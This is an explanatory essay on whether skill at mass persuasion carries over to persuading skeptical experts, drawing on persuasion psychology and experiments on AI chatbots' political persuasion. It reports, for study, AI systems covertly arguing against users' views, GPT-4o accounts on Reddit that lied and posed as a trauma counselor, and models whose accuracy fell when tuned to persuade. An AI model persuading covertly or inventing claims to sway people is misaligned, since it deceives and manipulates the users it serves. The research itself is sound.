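# Does skill at mass persuasion carry over to convincing skeptical experts one on one?

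## What the question means and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Some persuaders change a very large number of people slightly, while others need to change one person a lot. A campaign that moves a million voters by one point on a hundred-point scale can decide a close election, even if hardly any of them notice a change in themselves. But a company that wants a drug approved may have to convince a single toxicologist who has read the data and thinks the drug is dangerous, and moving that toxicologist by one point would achieve nothing.

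People often call a politician, or lately an AI model, persuasive without saying whom they persuade of what, as if swaying the public and convincing skeptical experts took the same talent. The difference matters for AI because some of the harms that researchers worry about would require persuading a whole public, and others would require persuading a few well-informed people. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, treats persuasion as "a loose family of abilities" that runs from winning an argument in dialogue to hijacking attention and inventing new religions. It is unclear how closely these abilities are related. Almost nobody has tested one persuader on both a mass audience and skeptical experts, so most answers are inferred from studies of only one of the two.

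### Mass and one-on-one persuasion

Mass persuasion means influencing many people through messages such as advertisements, posts and mailings, without having a conversation with each person. One-on-one persuasion means influencing one person through a conversation in which the persuader can answer that person's objections. The target is the person the persuader tries to influence.

Mass persuasion and one-on-one persuasion differ in feedback, attention and the target's knowledge, and these differences probably matter more than audience size. Someone who writes an advertisement has to guess the reader's objections and gets no second try, whereas in a conversation the other person states them. People can half-listen to a broadcast while doing something else, but a person in a conversation has to pay enough attention to reply. The average member of a mass audience knows little about most topics,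 while someone approached individually often knows a lot, which is frequently why they were approached.

These differences tend to occur together, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. If a campaign persuades the public but not a roomful of engineers, the cause could be the engineers' knowledge, their closer attention, or that nobody answered their questions. Chatbots partly separate these differences, because one system can hold individual conversations with a million people. By the definitions above, that is one-on-one persuasion repeated a million times, and success at it doesn't show that the same system could write a single message, such as a poster, that persuades a mass audience.

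Transfer is the degree to which skill at one kind of persuasion brings skill at another. The word can stand for three different claims:

- The same persuaders rank high at both. To check, give a group of persuaders both tasks and compare the rankings.
- The same methods work in both. To check, try one technique, such as piling up facts, on both kinds of target.
- Training for one improves the other. To check, coach persuaders on one task and test them on the other before and after.

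Any of these can be true without the others. A clever and hard-working persuader might top both rankings while doing quite different things in each. A copywriter who spends a year learning which headlines people click on may get no better at convincing toxicologists, even if clear writing helps with them too.

The word "expert" can describe either the target of persuasion or the persuader. An expert target has trained knowledge of the claim at issue, while a skeptic starts out disbelieving the claim, whether or not they know the subject. A layperson who rejects the official account of a terrorist attack is therefore a skeptic but not an expert. A cardiologist who already likes a new heart drug is an expert target but not a skeptic, and would have no special expertise when listening to a pitch for a tax shelter. Expert persuaders are people with proven or professional skill at persuading.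 Researchers have reported that AI beat experts of this kind, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in contests where the targets were ordinary members of the public.

### Two theories of the knowledgeable target

Psychologists have two standard accounts of why knowledge should matter. One is Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, which deals with how a message works. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message, and the model starts from the premise that the likelihood of such thinking varies from one situation to another (Petty, 2020, *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*). People who have both the motivation and the ability to think take the central route, weighing the arguments and coming up with objections. People who lack either one take the peripheral route, relying on cues such as the speaker's apparent authority or the number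 of arguments. Petty and Cacioppo expected opinions changed by the central route to last longer. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credit this model and a similar one by Shelly Chaiken with inspiring most of the persuasion research of their day.

An expert target is, by definition, able to evaluate the arguments. If the matter is also important to them, the model implies that good arguments will sway them far more than presentation will. A persuader who has built a career on presentation should then struggle to convince them.

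William McGuire's older account, from 1968, deals with how much change to expect. It splits persuasion into two steps. Reception, as Chaiken (1980) glosses it, covers attention and comprehension, and yielding is acceptance of what the person has taken in. A message has to clear both, so the probabilities multiply:

P(change) = P(reception) × P(yielding, given reception)

Well-informed people are more likely to encounter and understand a message on their subject, but less likely to accept it if it contradicts what they know. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

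| Target (invented figures) | Reception of a broadcast | Yielding once received | Chance of change, broadcast | Chance of change, conversation (reception = 1) | Gain from conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Moderately informed person | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A broadcast is most persuasive to people with moderate expertise, because they take in more of it than novices do and resist it less than experts do. If conversation only ensures that the target takes in the message, it increases persuasion most for novices and hardly at all for experts. The gain is (1 − reception) × yielding, and both factors are small for experts.

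That assumption is doubtful, because a good conversationalist also answers objections, which ought to raise yielding. Suppose the persuader's answers double the expert's yielding, from 0.1 to 0.2. The chance of change then rises from 0.09 to 0.20, and only 0.01 of that rise comes from better reception. If real numbers are similar, persuading an expert depends almost entirely on overcoming informed objections. Catching attention and being easy to follow, which are a large part of a broadcaster's craft, would add almost nothing.

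The same arithmetic shows why results from mass audiences reveal little about experts. In another invented audience of 1,000 people, 600 are novices, 350 are moderately informed and 50 are experts. The broadcast changes about 178 minds, including those of four or five experts. If it had failed with every expert, the total would have been 174, and a researcher looking at the average could not have told the difference.

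Political scientists used McGuire's account to explain public opinion. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, lists the two-step model among the ideas he borrowed for his influential 1992 book on the subject. His reception axiom, reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, is that people more engaged with an issue are more likely to encounter and understand messages about it. His resistance axiom, quoted in the course handout *Zaller's RAS Model*, is that people resist arguments that conflict with their leanings only to the extent that they have the background information to notice the conflict. *The RAS Model*, a test of Zaller's theory, adds that even the least aware people should receive a very intense and familiar message, so awareness then makes less difference to reception. This qualification fits the conversation column of the table.

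Not everyone accepts that knowledge sorts people in this way. Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, developed a rival theory in which opinion changes uniformly across the public, and tested it on attitudes to the Vietnam War and defense spending. *Competence, counterarguing, and attitude change* (1969) challenged the reception half of the explanation, proposing that competent people change their minds less because they argue back more, and that differences in what they take in probably have little to do with it.

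### What experiments found about knowledge and resistance

The psychologist Wendy Wood ran the best-known early experiments on prior knowledge. *Retrieval of Attitude-Relevant Information From Memory* (Wood, 1982) reports the first, in which students at the University of Massachusetts had two minutes to list facts they believed about preserving the environment and two more to list things they had done about it. One to two weeks later, 65 of the students read an interview with a supposed biology graduate student who argued that preservation hurts the economy and ties up land needed for housing and farming. They then rated their opinion again on a 15-point scale. Later work by Wood and others, including *Working Knowledge, Cognitive Processing, and Attitudes* (Biek, Wood and Chaiken, 1996), uses the term "working knowledge" for the information people can readily recall about a topic.

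Students who had listed more facts and actions changed their opinions less. Adjusted for starting opinions, the score was 5.68 for those who had listed few of both and 3.26 for those who had listed many of both, with higher numbers meaning a bigger move toward the message. Students who had listed many actions also wrote down more counterarguments (2.62 on average, against 1.43) and fewer favorable thoughts. When Wood controlled for counterarguments, working knowledge predicted resistance less well, so arguing back seems to explain some but not all of the effect.

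Differences in reception explained little of the resistance. All but two of the students could state the position they had read, and the knowledgeable ones recalled no more of the arguments than the others. A laboratory reading task brings reception close to its maximum for everyone, much as a conversation would. The remaining resistance came from students who took in the message but did not accept it.

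The follow-up tests more directly whether methods transfer. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, gave 120 students in Milwaukee one of four messages against preservation. The arguments were either strong, with evidence from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, or weak, with support such as the opinion of a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company. Each set came in a short version and a long version, which used about twice as many words to present essentially the same information.

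Strong arguments persuaded the most knowledgeable students more than weak ones did, regardless of message length. The least knowledgeable students were persuaded more by long messages than short ones, and the strength of the arguments made no difference. The long, weak message was the most effective of the four with this group, whose adjusted final opinion after reading it was 5.86. The most knowledgeable students who read it ended at 2.93, from an average starting point of 2.18.

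This evidence is limited. Each combination of message and knowledge level had only 8 to 14 students, and the differences in how the groups responded to strength and to length did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference for length fell well short. The experiments also involved no conversation. The "high knowledge" group consisted of psychology students who had listed a total of more than six facts and actions in four minutes, so they knew far less than a toxicologist would. Students who listed more also tended to care more about the topic, so interest may explain some of the effect that the experiments attributed to knowledge.

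An expert target is best defined by knowledge of the subject in question, since resistance seems to come from that knowledge, and general cleverness or a good memory is a poor substitute. Wood and colleagues found that students who could list a lot about a different topic, psychological research, were no harder to persuade about the environment. Wood had found nearly the same three years earlier, when knowledge about abortion had no effect and experience with psychological research had only a weaker one.

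### How studies measure persuasion

The usual method is to ask people for their opinion, expose some of them to a message, and ask again. A control group gives the same ratings but gets no persuasive message, or one about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between two differences:

shift = (after − before, persuaded group) − (after − before, control group)

On a scale from 0 to 100, the result is a shift in percentage points (pp). The control group matters because ratings also change for other reasons, such as answering the same question twice. Wood's 1982 experiment had no control group. Its students moved by an average of 1.86 points on the 15-point scale, or about 13 pp, but some unknown part of that shift might have happened without the interview. This is less of a problem for comparisons between more and less knowledgeable students, since both groups answered twice.

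In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two survey experiments with about 1,800 Americans each. The AI model GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration, or on teachers' political opinions in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message and some read one tailored to their background. Others had a six-turn exchange in which the model either argued with them directly or interviewed them to draw out their own reasons for changing their views. Nearly all of these treatments shifted participants' views, by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to the control groups. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 percentage points.

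Argyle and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that deeper engagement persuades more, though they note that their conversations were short. McGuire's formula suggests another explanation. People who are paid to answer a survey read the message on the screen, so reception of the single message was already high and conversation could do little to raise it. Outside a survey, where most people scroll past, the gap in persuasion between conversation and a single message could be much wider. The participants were also a cross-section of the public, so the result doesn't show whether conversation would help persuade a specialist.

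Some studies report shifts in standard deviations instead of percentage points. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are, and dividing a shift by it allows comparisons between studies that used different scales. But these comparisons can mislead when one audience's answers are more spread out than another's. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points among the public and 10 among a group of specialists who mostly agree, the same 3-point shift is 0.1 standard deviations for the public and 0.3 for the specialists.

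An average also doesn't show how many people moved, or how far. The average shifts by 3 pp if everyone moves 3 points, but also if 3 people in 100 move from one end of the scale to the other and the rest don't move at all. The two may have much the same effect on an election. But when a single expert has to sign a form, all that matters is whether the expert moves far enough to sign, and an average from a large sample is a poor guide to that.

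What people report thinking can differ from what they do. Petty lists attitudes as only one influence on behavior, alongside social norms, habits and people's sense of their own abilities. Some researchers have therefore measured behavior outside the laboratory. Kallgren and Wood (1986), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Attitude-Behavior Consistency*, contacted people at home about two weeks after measuring their opinions and asked them to sign and circulate environmental petitions and to join a recycling project. Most studies use weaker measures. Argyle and colleagues asked whether people would vote for a candidate who held the position the AI had argued for, and they call stated voting intention an imperfect proxy for behavior. Opinion ratings may also be a poor guide to voting. Zaller, reviewing twenty years of research, reports the political scientist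 Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but then give those positions little weight when they choose whom to vote for.

Laboratory results may overstate any persuader's skill. Participants have agreed to listen, nobody interrupts, and they lose nothing by changing their minds. Linch judges that AI systems outperform professionals under these conditions, but that, based on their visible effects in the world, they probably rank somewhere between the median person and the median professional.

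### Three views

Three views of how mass persuasion relates to one-on-one persuasion are worth testing against cases. The first is that persuasion is largely a single ability, so whoever is best at persuading the public will also tend to be best at persuading experts, even if experts change their minds less. The second is that the two are separate abilities, so success with crowds is weak evidence of success with a specialist. The third is that access and trust limit influence more than skill does, so the outcome depends largely on who gets a hearing and whom the listener already believes.

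## Voters who do not have to listen

Voters can ignore a political campaign, and most of them do most of the time. Elections are therefore a good place to look for limits on influence that have little to do with the persuader's skill. Political scientists also ran dozens of experiments on campaign persuasion before capable chatbots existed, and those results provide a benchmark.

### Advertising and canvassing before chatbots

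*The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context…* (Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 similar experiments, run week after week during the 2016 US presidential campaign. About 34,000 members of an online panel watched either real campaign advertisements, of which 49 were tested, or a nonpolitical one, and then answered questions about the candidates. The average campaign advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or roughly 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100, and voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points. Coppock and colleagues also looked for circumstances in which advertisements worked much better and found none. Attacks worked about as well as positive messages, and early advertisements about as well as late ones.

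The panel members watched because a survey asked them to, so the effect of actually airing an advertisement is presumably smaller.

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments, including nine of their own, in which real campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and left others alone. Their best estimate of the effect of contact on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. Contact did persuade voters when it came long before election day and the effect was measured immediately, but the effect faded. It also persuaded voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing side worked unusually hard to identify persuadable voters.

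Some of these campaigns sent mail and others knocked on doors. Doorstep conversations are one-on-one persuasion, so talking to voters individually did not solve the problem. Part of the reason is probably that general election voters already know each candidate's party, and a canvasser can add little to that.

AI models persuade people better than advertisements do when both have the audience's attention. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Other researchers had chatbots argue for candidates during real election campaigns. The American chatbot shifted opinions by 3.9 points, about four times the effect of the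 average advertisement tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute think tank. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points.

These comparisons are between two things that people agreed to sit through. They are good evidence that a chatbot persuades better than a thirty-second film, but they can't show what happens when people are free to do something else.

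### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment that comes much closer to ordinary use. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group had a custom-built chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without saying that it was doing so. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third also had an unmodified chatbot, then a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

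Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. If ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points on a 0 to 100 scale, these shifts would be about 1 and 11 points. Kalla also expresses the results as changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in the answers to a yes-or-no question about the policy. Those are changes in the share of people who give a particular answer, so they are not comparable with average shifts on a rating scale.

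When Kalla had the AI argue openly and directly with similar people about the same policy, they changed their views a good deal, about as much as people do in other experiments. So the covert chatbot's small effect is unlikely to be due to stubborn participants or to a policy on which opinions rarely move.

It is less clear why the covert version had so little effect. The two treatments differed in how much argument people got as well as in openness. An economic policy may not come up often while someone is asking for recipes and help with spreadsheets. Suppose it came up with only one user in ten, and the covert arguments worked on those users as well as the open conversation did. The average shift would then be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. If the topic came up with everybody, the covert arguments must have been weak. The open conversation also came after the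 weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade before anyone measured it.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. That seems right for a chatbot that waits for users to raise politics. A company could make its chatbot bring up politics unprompted, which would give it more chances to persuade but would be harder to hide.

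The result means that how well a system persuades in a dedicated conversation is a poor guide to how well the same kind of system persuades when it has to work around whatever the user came to do. Both settings involve persuading laypeople one on one, so a change of setting alone can cut the effect by a factor of ten, even without switching to a mass audience or a skeptical expert.

### AI in the 2026 midterm campaigns

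American campaigns used AI in two main ways in 2026, to make advertisements and to text voters.

AI-generated advertisements got most of the attention. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that in the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign paid for a fabricated 40-second clip of the incumbent, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic candidate. Cornyn's side answered in March with an entirely AI-generated video. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, a blog essay published two weeks after the election, Tadepalli (2026) cites the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, to put campaign spending on AI-generated advertisements at $187 million or more. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that and lost badly. Tadepalli adds that campaigns themselves acknowledged that the advertisements weren't very effective. FiftyPlusOne's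 *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* warns of growing evidence that they backfire, in a country where people are deeply skeptical of AI.

These results, however poor, are weak evidence of how well AI argues. There is no obvious reason why an advertisement with synthetic pictures should have more than the small effects that Coppock and colleagues measured for advertisements. Here, AI mostly changes the cost of production.

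The text messages are a better test, since they put a chatbot into conversation with voters. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. Convos, a company that sells the service, advises campaigns to keep the opening to a sentence, an introduction and a question. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the chatbots work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations in a day. Some only record what voters care about, while others try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, told CBS News of being "personally pretty against AI" and said that choosing to use a chatbot was probably the most complicated decision of the campaign.

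Few voters answered. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, puts the response rate for one campaign at 1.7 percent. Other reports suggest that this was not unusually low. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a Convos chatbot to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them, or about 0.9 percent, responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

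Vendors sometimes give higher numbers. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another texting company, told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond. But he also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both statements could be true if each voter received several texts, but a company that sells texting has a reason to quote the higher figure.

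People are also tired of political texts. A Cleveland voter told NPR about getting as many as five a day and feeling "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter, who chairs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that texting worked until campaigns overused it, and she doubted that AI should "rescue channels that people already hate". Campaign texts make only a slight difference even in the simpler job of getting supporters to vote, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*.

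### The arithmetic of reach

A simple product captures what these campaigns were up against:

total influence = reach × share who engage × average effect on those who engage

Reach is the number of people contacted. Leaving it out gives the average effect per person contacted, which can be compared with the effect of an advertisement or a mailing.

For the last factor, take 13.9 pp, the shift that AI produced in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a set of experiments that pitted AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers. With a reply rate of 1.7 percent, the average shift is

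0.017 × 13.9 ≈ 0.24 pp

The table repeats the calculation for the other reply rates.

| Case | Share who reply | Average shift per voter contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | 1.7% | 0.24 pp |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court election | 0.9% | 0.13 pp |
| Vector Political, conversations per text sent | 0.8–1.2% | 0.11–0.17 pp |
| Vector Political, stated response rate | 5–10% | 0.7–1.4 pp |

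A more persuasive AI would hardly change this. Even if it could move everyone who replied by 50 percentage points, which no experiment has come close to, the campaign with a 1.7 percent reply rate would shift its voters by only 0.85 points on average. In McGuire's terms, reception is so low that yielding barely matters, the opposite of the situation with an expert who has agreed to talk.

The average effect is probably smaller than 0.24 pp, partly because that estimate counts every reply as a full conversation. Some replies will have been requests to stop texting. Tadepalli reports that only 10 to 20 percent of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more, and Santalucia gives the same range for people who exchanged at least ten texts. If only they experience the full effect, the average falls to between 0.02 and 0.05 pp.

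The effect also fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier set of experiments, found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the 0.24 pp effect faded at the same rate, a text conversation held a month before the election would have an effect of about 0.1 pp by election day.

Voters also know that a campaign text comes from someone with an obvious motive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the researchers presented a chatbot to participants as outreach from a campaign promoting a policy, and they report that disclosing its intent to persuade made it less persuasive. A voter's choice of candidate may also be harder to influence than their opinion on a policy. Using the 3.9 points from the American election experiment instead of 13.9 gives an average shift of 0.07 percentage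 points in the 1.7 percent campaign.

The opening text might still have a small effect on people who read it and don't reply. Those who do reply may be unusually open to persuasion, particularly if the campaign has targeted undecided voters, as the Wisconsin group did. They may equally be loyal supporters whose minds don't need changing, or opponents who want an argument. The Spokesman-Review, reporting on the election experiments, said the challenge for campaigns is getting skeptical voters to talk to a chatbot at all.

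A tiny average effect can still be worthwhile if it is cheap enough to produce. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people. An AI conversation costs almost nothing compared with a canvasser's time, but the campaign still has to pay to find voters willing to have one.

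### The dispute over the laboratory and the world

Most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under "enforced exposure" (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*). Researchers disagree about how much of the effect remains when people can ignore the message.

Tadepalli thinks very little of the persuasion seen in experiments carries over to real voters. People in experiments read long, informative paragraphs and trust the AI by default, while a canvasser has to keep a stranger from shutting the door. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also calls persuasiveness the easy part, since getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder. Linch also trusts visible real-world effects over the few available experiments, though with moderate uncertainty.

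Their case rests partly on expected effects that have not appeared. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages were changing minds, whichever side used them more should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Republicans did most of the AI advertising, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations run from Russia, China and Iran using ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on the subject covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

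The polling argument is weaker than it seems because an election has no control group, so nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Polls can miss by four points for many reasons, and an error that large would hide an effect of a quarter of a point. Election results can rule out a national swing of several points from AI advertising, but they can't distinguish a small effect from none. The influence operations are better evidence about attention than about argument, because they mostly failed to find an audience and so had little chance to persuade anyone.

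*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behavior as well as on attitudes. This is evidence against the idea that the gap exists because people in experiments report new opinions and never act on them. But the people in those experiments had also agreed to have the conversation, which most voters don't do.

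In an unauthorized experiment, researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. According to Linch, the accounts seem to have changed minds more often than about 98 percent of real users did. They also lied freely, in one case by posing as a trauma counselor. The experiment took place outside the laboratory, but its audience had come to hear opposing arguments.

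Campaigns have only begun to use conversational AI, so the absence of a visible national effect is weak evidence about what the method could do. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for over 100 in 2026, and by the summer it had reached roughly half that number, according to NPR. Clients often preferred to keep their use of the technology quiet. Wider adoption would increase reach, but it might well reduce the share of people who engage, because voters would get even more messages of a kind they already dislike.

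The better reply is that AI doesn't need to seek out voters, because many already go to it. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes how chatbots have become a source of information for voters and how campaigns are learning to influence the answers. Jordan Haines, chief technology officer of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control, more control than they realize" over what chatbots say about them. Haines's team has built a system called CampSight for this work.

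Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate has chosen the topic and will probably read the answer, so the 1.7 percent reply rate is not a problem here. The exchange is also closer to Kalla's open conversation than to the covert one. A campaign that publishes material hoping chatbots will repeat it still has much less control than a company that writes its chatbot's instructions. Informative answers are often not attempts to persuade, but some users ask outright for a recommendation. Matt Lusty, a Utah campaign consultant, told KSL about asking ChatGPT in 2024 whom a "MAGA Republican" should vote for. It recommended a candidate based on a Donald Trump endorsement that the candidate did not have.

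## The same AI models tested on different persuasion tasks

Researchers can test the same unchanged AI model on two persuasion tasks in the same week, with hundreds of randomly assigned people on each. No human persuader can be tested so easily, so these experiments are the closest thing to a direct test of whether persuasive skill transfers between tasks. They compare written messages with conversations, effects on opinions with effects on actions, and politics with money, health and shopping.

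None of these studies tested persuasion on experts. The participants were mostly ordinary adults who take surveys for pay, so the results show how far skill carries over from one task to another with laypeople. Any conclusion about experts is an inference.

### A message and a conversation from the same model

The largest comparison is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Most participants in the persuasion groups had a conversation with a model that argued for an assigned position. Others read a 200-word argument written by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversation was more persuasive than the written argument by 2.94 percentage points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5.

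*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that the written arguments still had effects of 6.1 and 6.9 percentage points, about two thirds of what the conversations achieved. Most of what makes these models persuasive in conversation is apparently present in a short text that can't respond to the reader. This is some evidence for a shared skill, at least when people read the text because a survey shows it to them.

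The remaining third could come from answering people's objections or from saying more. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In similar experiments by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot wrote a median of 614 to 757 words, at least three times the length of the written arguments here. A 700-word essay might have closed some of the gap. The distinction matters because a model would need to answer objections to persuade experts, while any extra material could be put in a pamphlet.

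Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation in their experiments, though they had predicted that the interviews would work best. The interviews, in which the model offered no arguments or information of its own, often did worst, and on immigration they had no clear effect.

Sample size and the size of the overall effect partly explain why the two sets of experiments disagreed, so their results may conflict less than they seem to. In the larger study, conversation added about half to the effect of a written message. The treatments that Argyle and colleagues tested shifted opinions by only 2.5 to 4 pp. If a written message moves people by 3 pp, conversation would add only 1.5 pp, and Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reliably detect differences that small.

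The tasks also differed in ways that would favor conversation in the larger study, which used longer conversations and newer models. Argyle and colleagues chose immigration and teachers' politics because Americans are divided over them, and many people will have already heard the main arguments. The British experiments covered hundreds of issues, and a chatbot had a better chance of telling people something new about the more obscure ones.

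*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants, but it does little to settle the matter. It tested whether AI does better relative to human persuaders in conversation than in single messages, which is a slightly different question from whether conversation is more persuasive. When the analysis considered format alone, the difference was about 0.05 standard deviations in favor of conversation and was not statistically significant. When it also adjusted for the model and the subject, the difference grew to 0.49 and became significant.

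Hölbling and colleagues warn that the adjusted figure may come from fitting too many factors to too few results, and their list of studies supports this concern. Every result for a Claude model came from a conversation, and every result for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 came from a single message. GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but the conversations were about politics and the messages were about health. Adjustment cannot reliably separate the effects of format, model and subject in twelve results distributed this way. The British experiments deserve more weight because they randomly assigned the format and kept the model the same.

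### Scale, training, prompting and personalization

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also measured what makes a model more persuasive in conversation.

| Change to the model | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in its initial training | 1.59 pp |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 pp |
| Picking the reply predicted to persuade most (open Llama models) | 2.32 pp |
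| Picking the reply predicted to persuade most (commercial models) | 0.63 pp |
| Training on successful conversations (open Llama models) | 0.26 pp, not significant |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 pp |
| Personalization | 0.43 pp |

Persuasiveness seems to depend on more than the general ability that comes with model size. Among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, bigger ones were more persuasive, but this pattern mostly disappeared among commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.76 percentage points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) or Grok-3 (9.05), even though outsiders believe both of those models are considerably larger. How a company trains its model after the initial stage seems to matter more than size.

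The most effective training method used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations, to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 to 9 percentage points, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

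That result may not show the third sense of transfer, in which training for one task improves another, because the researchers trained and tested the judge on political conversations with paid British participants. The judge may have learned how to argue well, or only what this audience responds to.

Personalization had little effect, although people often name it as the special danger of AI persuasion. The models received a person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts such as age, gender and party. No version made the models even 1 percentage point more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, ranks personalization well below the number of factual claims a model makes. Tailoring also didn't clearly help the single messages that Argyle and colleagues tested, where the model had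 no other way to learn about its reader. This suggests that personalization's small effect in conversations isn't just due to people revealing their views as they talk.

These results concern age, party and opinions on public issues. An expert's reasons for doubt are more specific, such as a flaw in how a trial measured liver damage, and knowing them in advance might help a persuader much more. Argyle and colleagues allow for this possibility, suggesting that some hard-to-obtain background information might be more useful than what they gave the model.

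Inaccuracy is a bigger obstacle to carrying this skill over to experts. The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. AISI suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. The false claims probably aren't what persuades people, since a Llama model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

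The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. These people were skeptics, but they also had more room to move on the scale. Almost 30 percent of the model's claims under that combination were inaccurate. A housing economist would catch some wrong figures about housing policy that most laypeople would miss, and might then discount everything else the model had said. If so, training a model to persuade the public could make it less convincing to specialists, though nobody has tested this.

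### Opinions and actions

Many of the same researchers then asked whether a model that changes opinions also gets people to act. In two experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on topics such as protecting trees and the treatment of pigs. The researchers counted only people who finished signing, which meant entering a name and email address on a separate page. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

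The versions that changed opinions the most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of instructions. Across those 15 combinations, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

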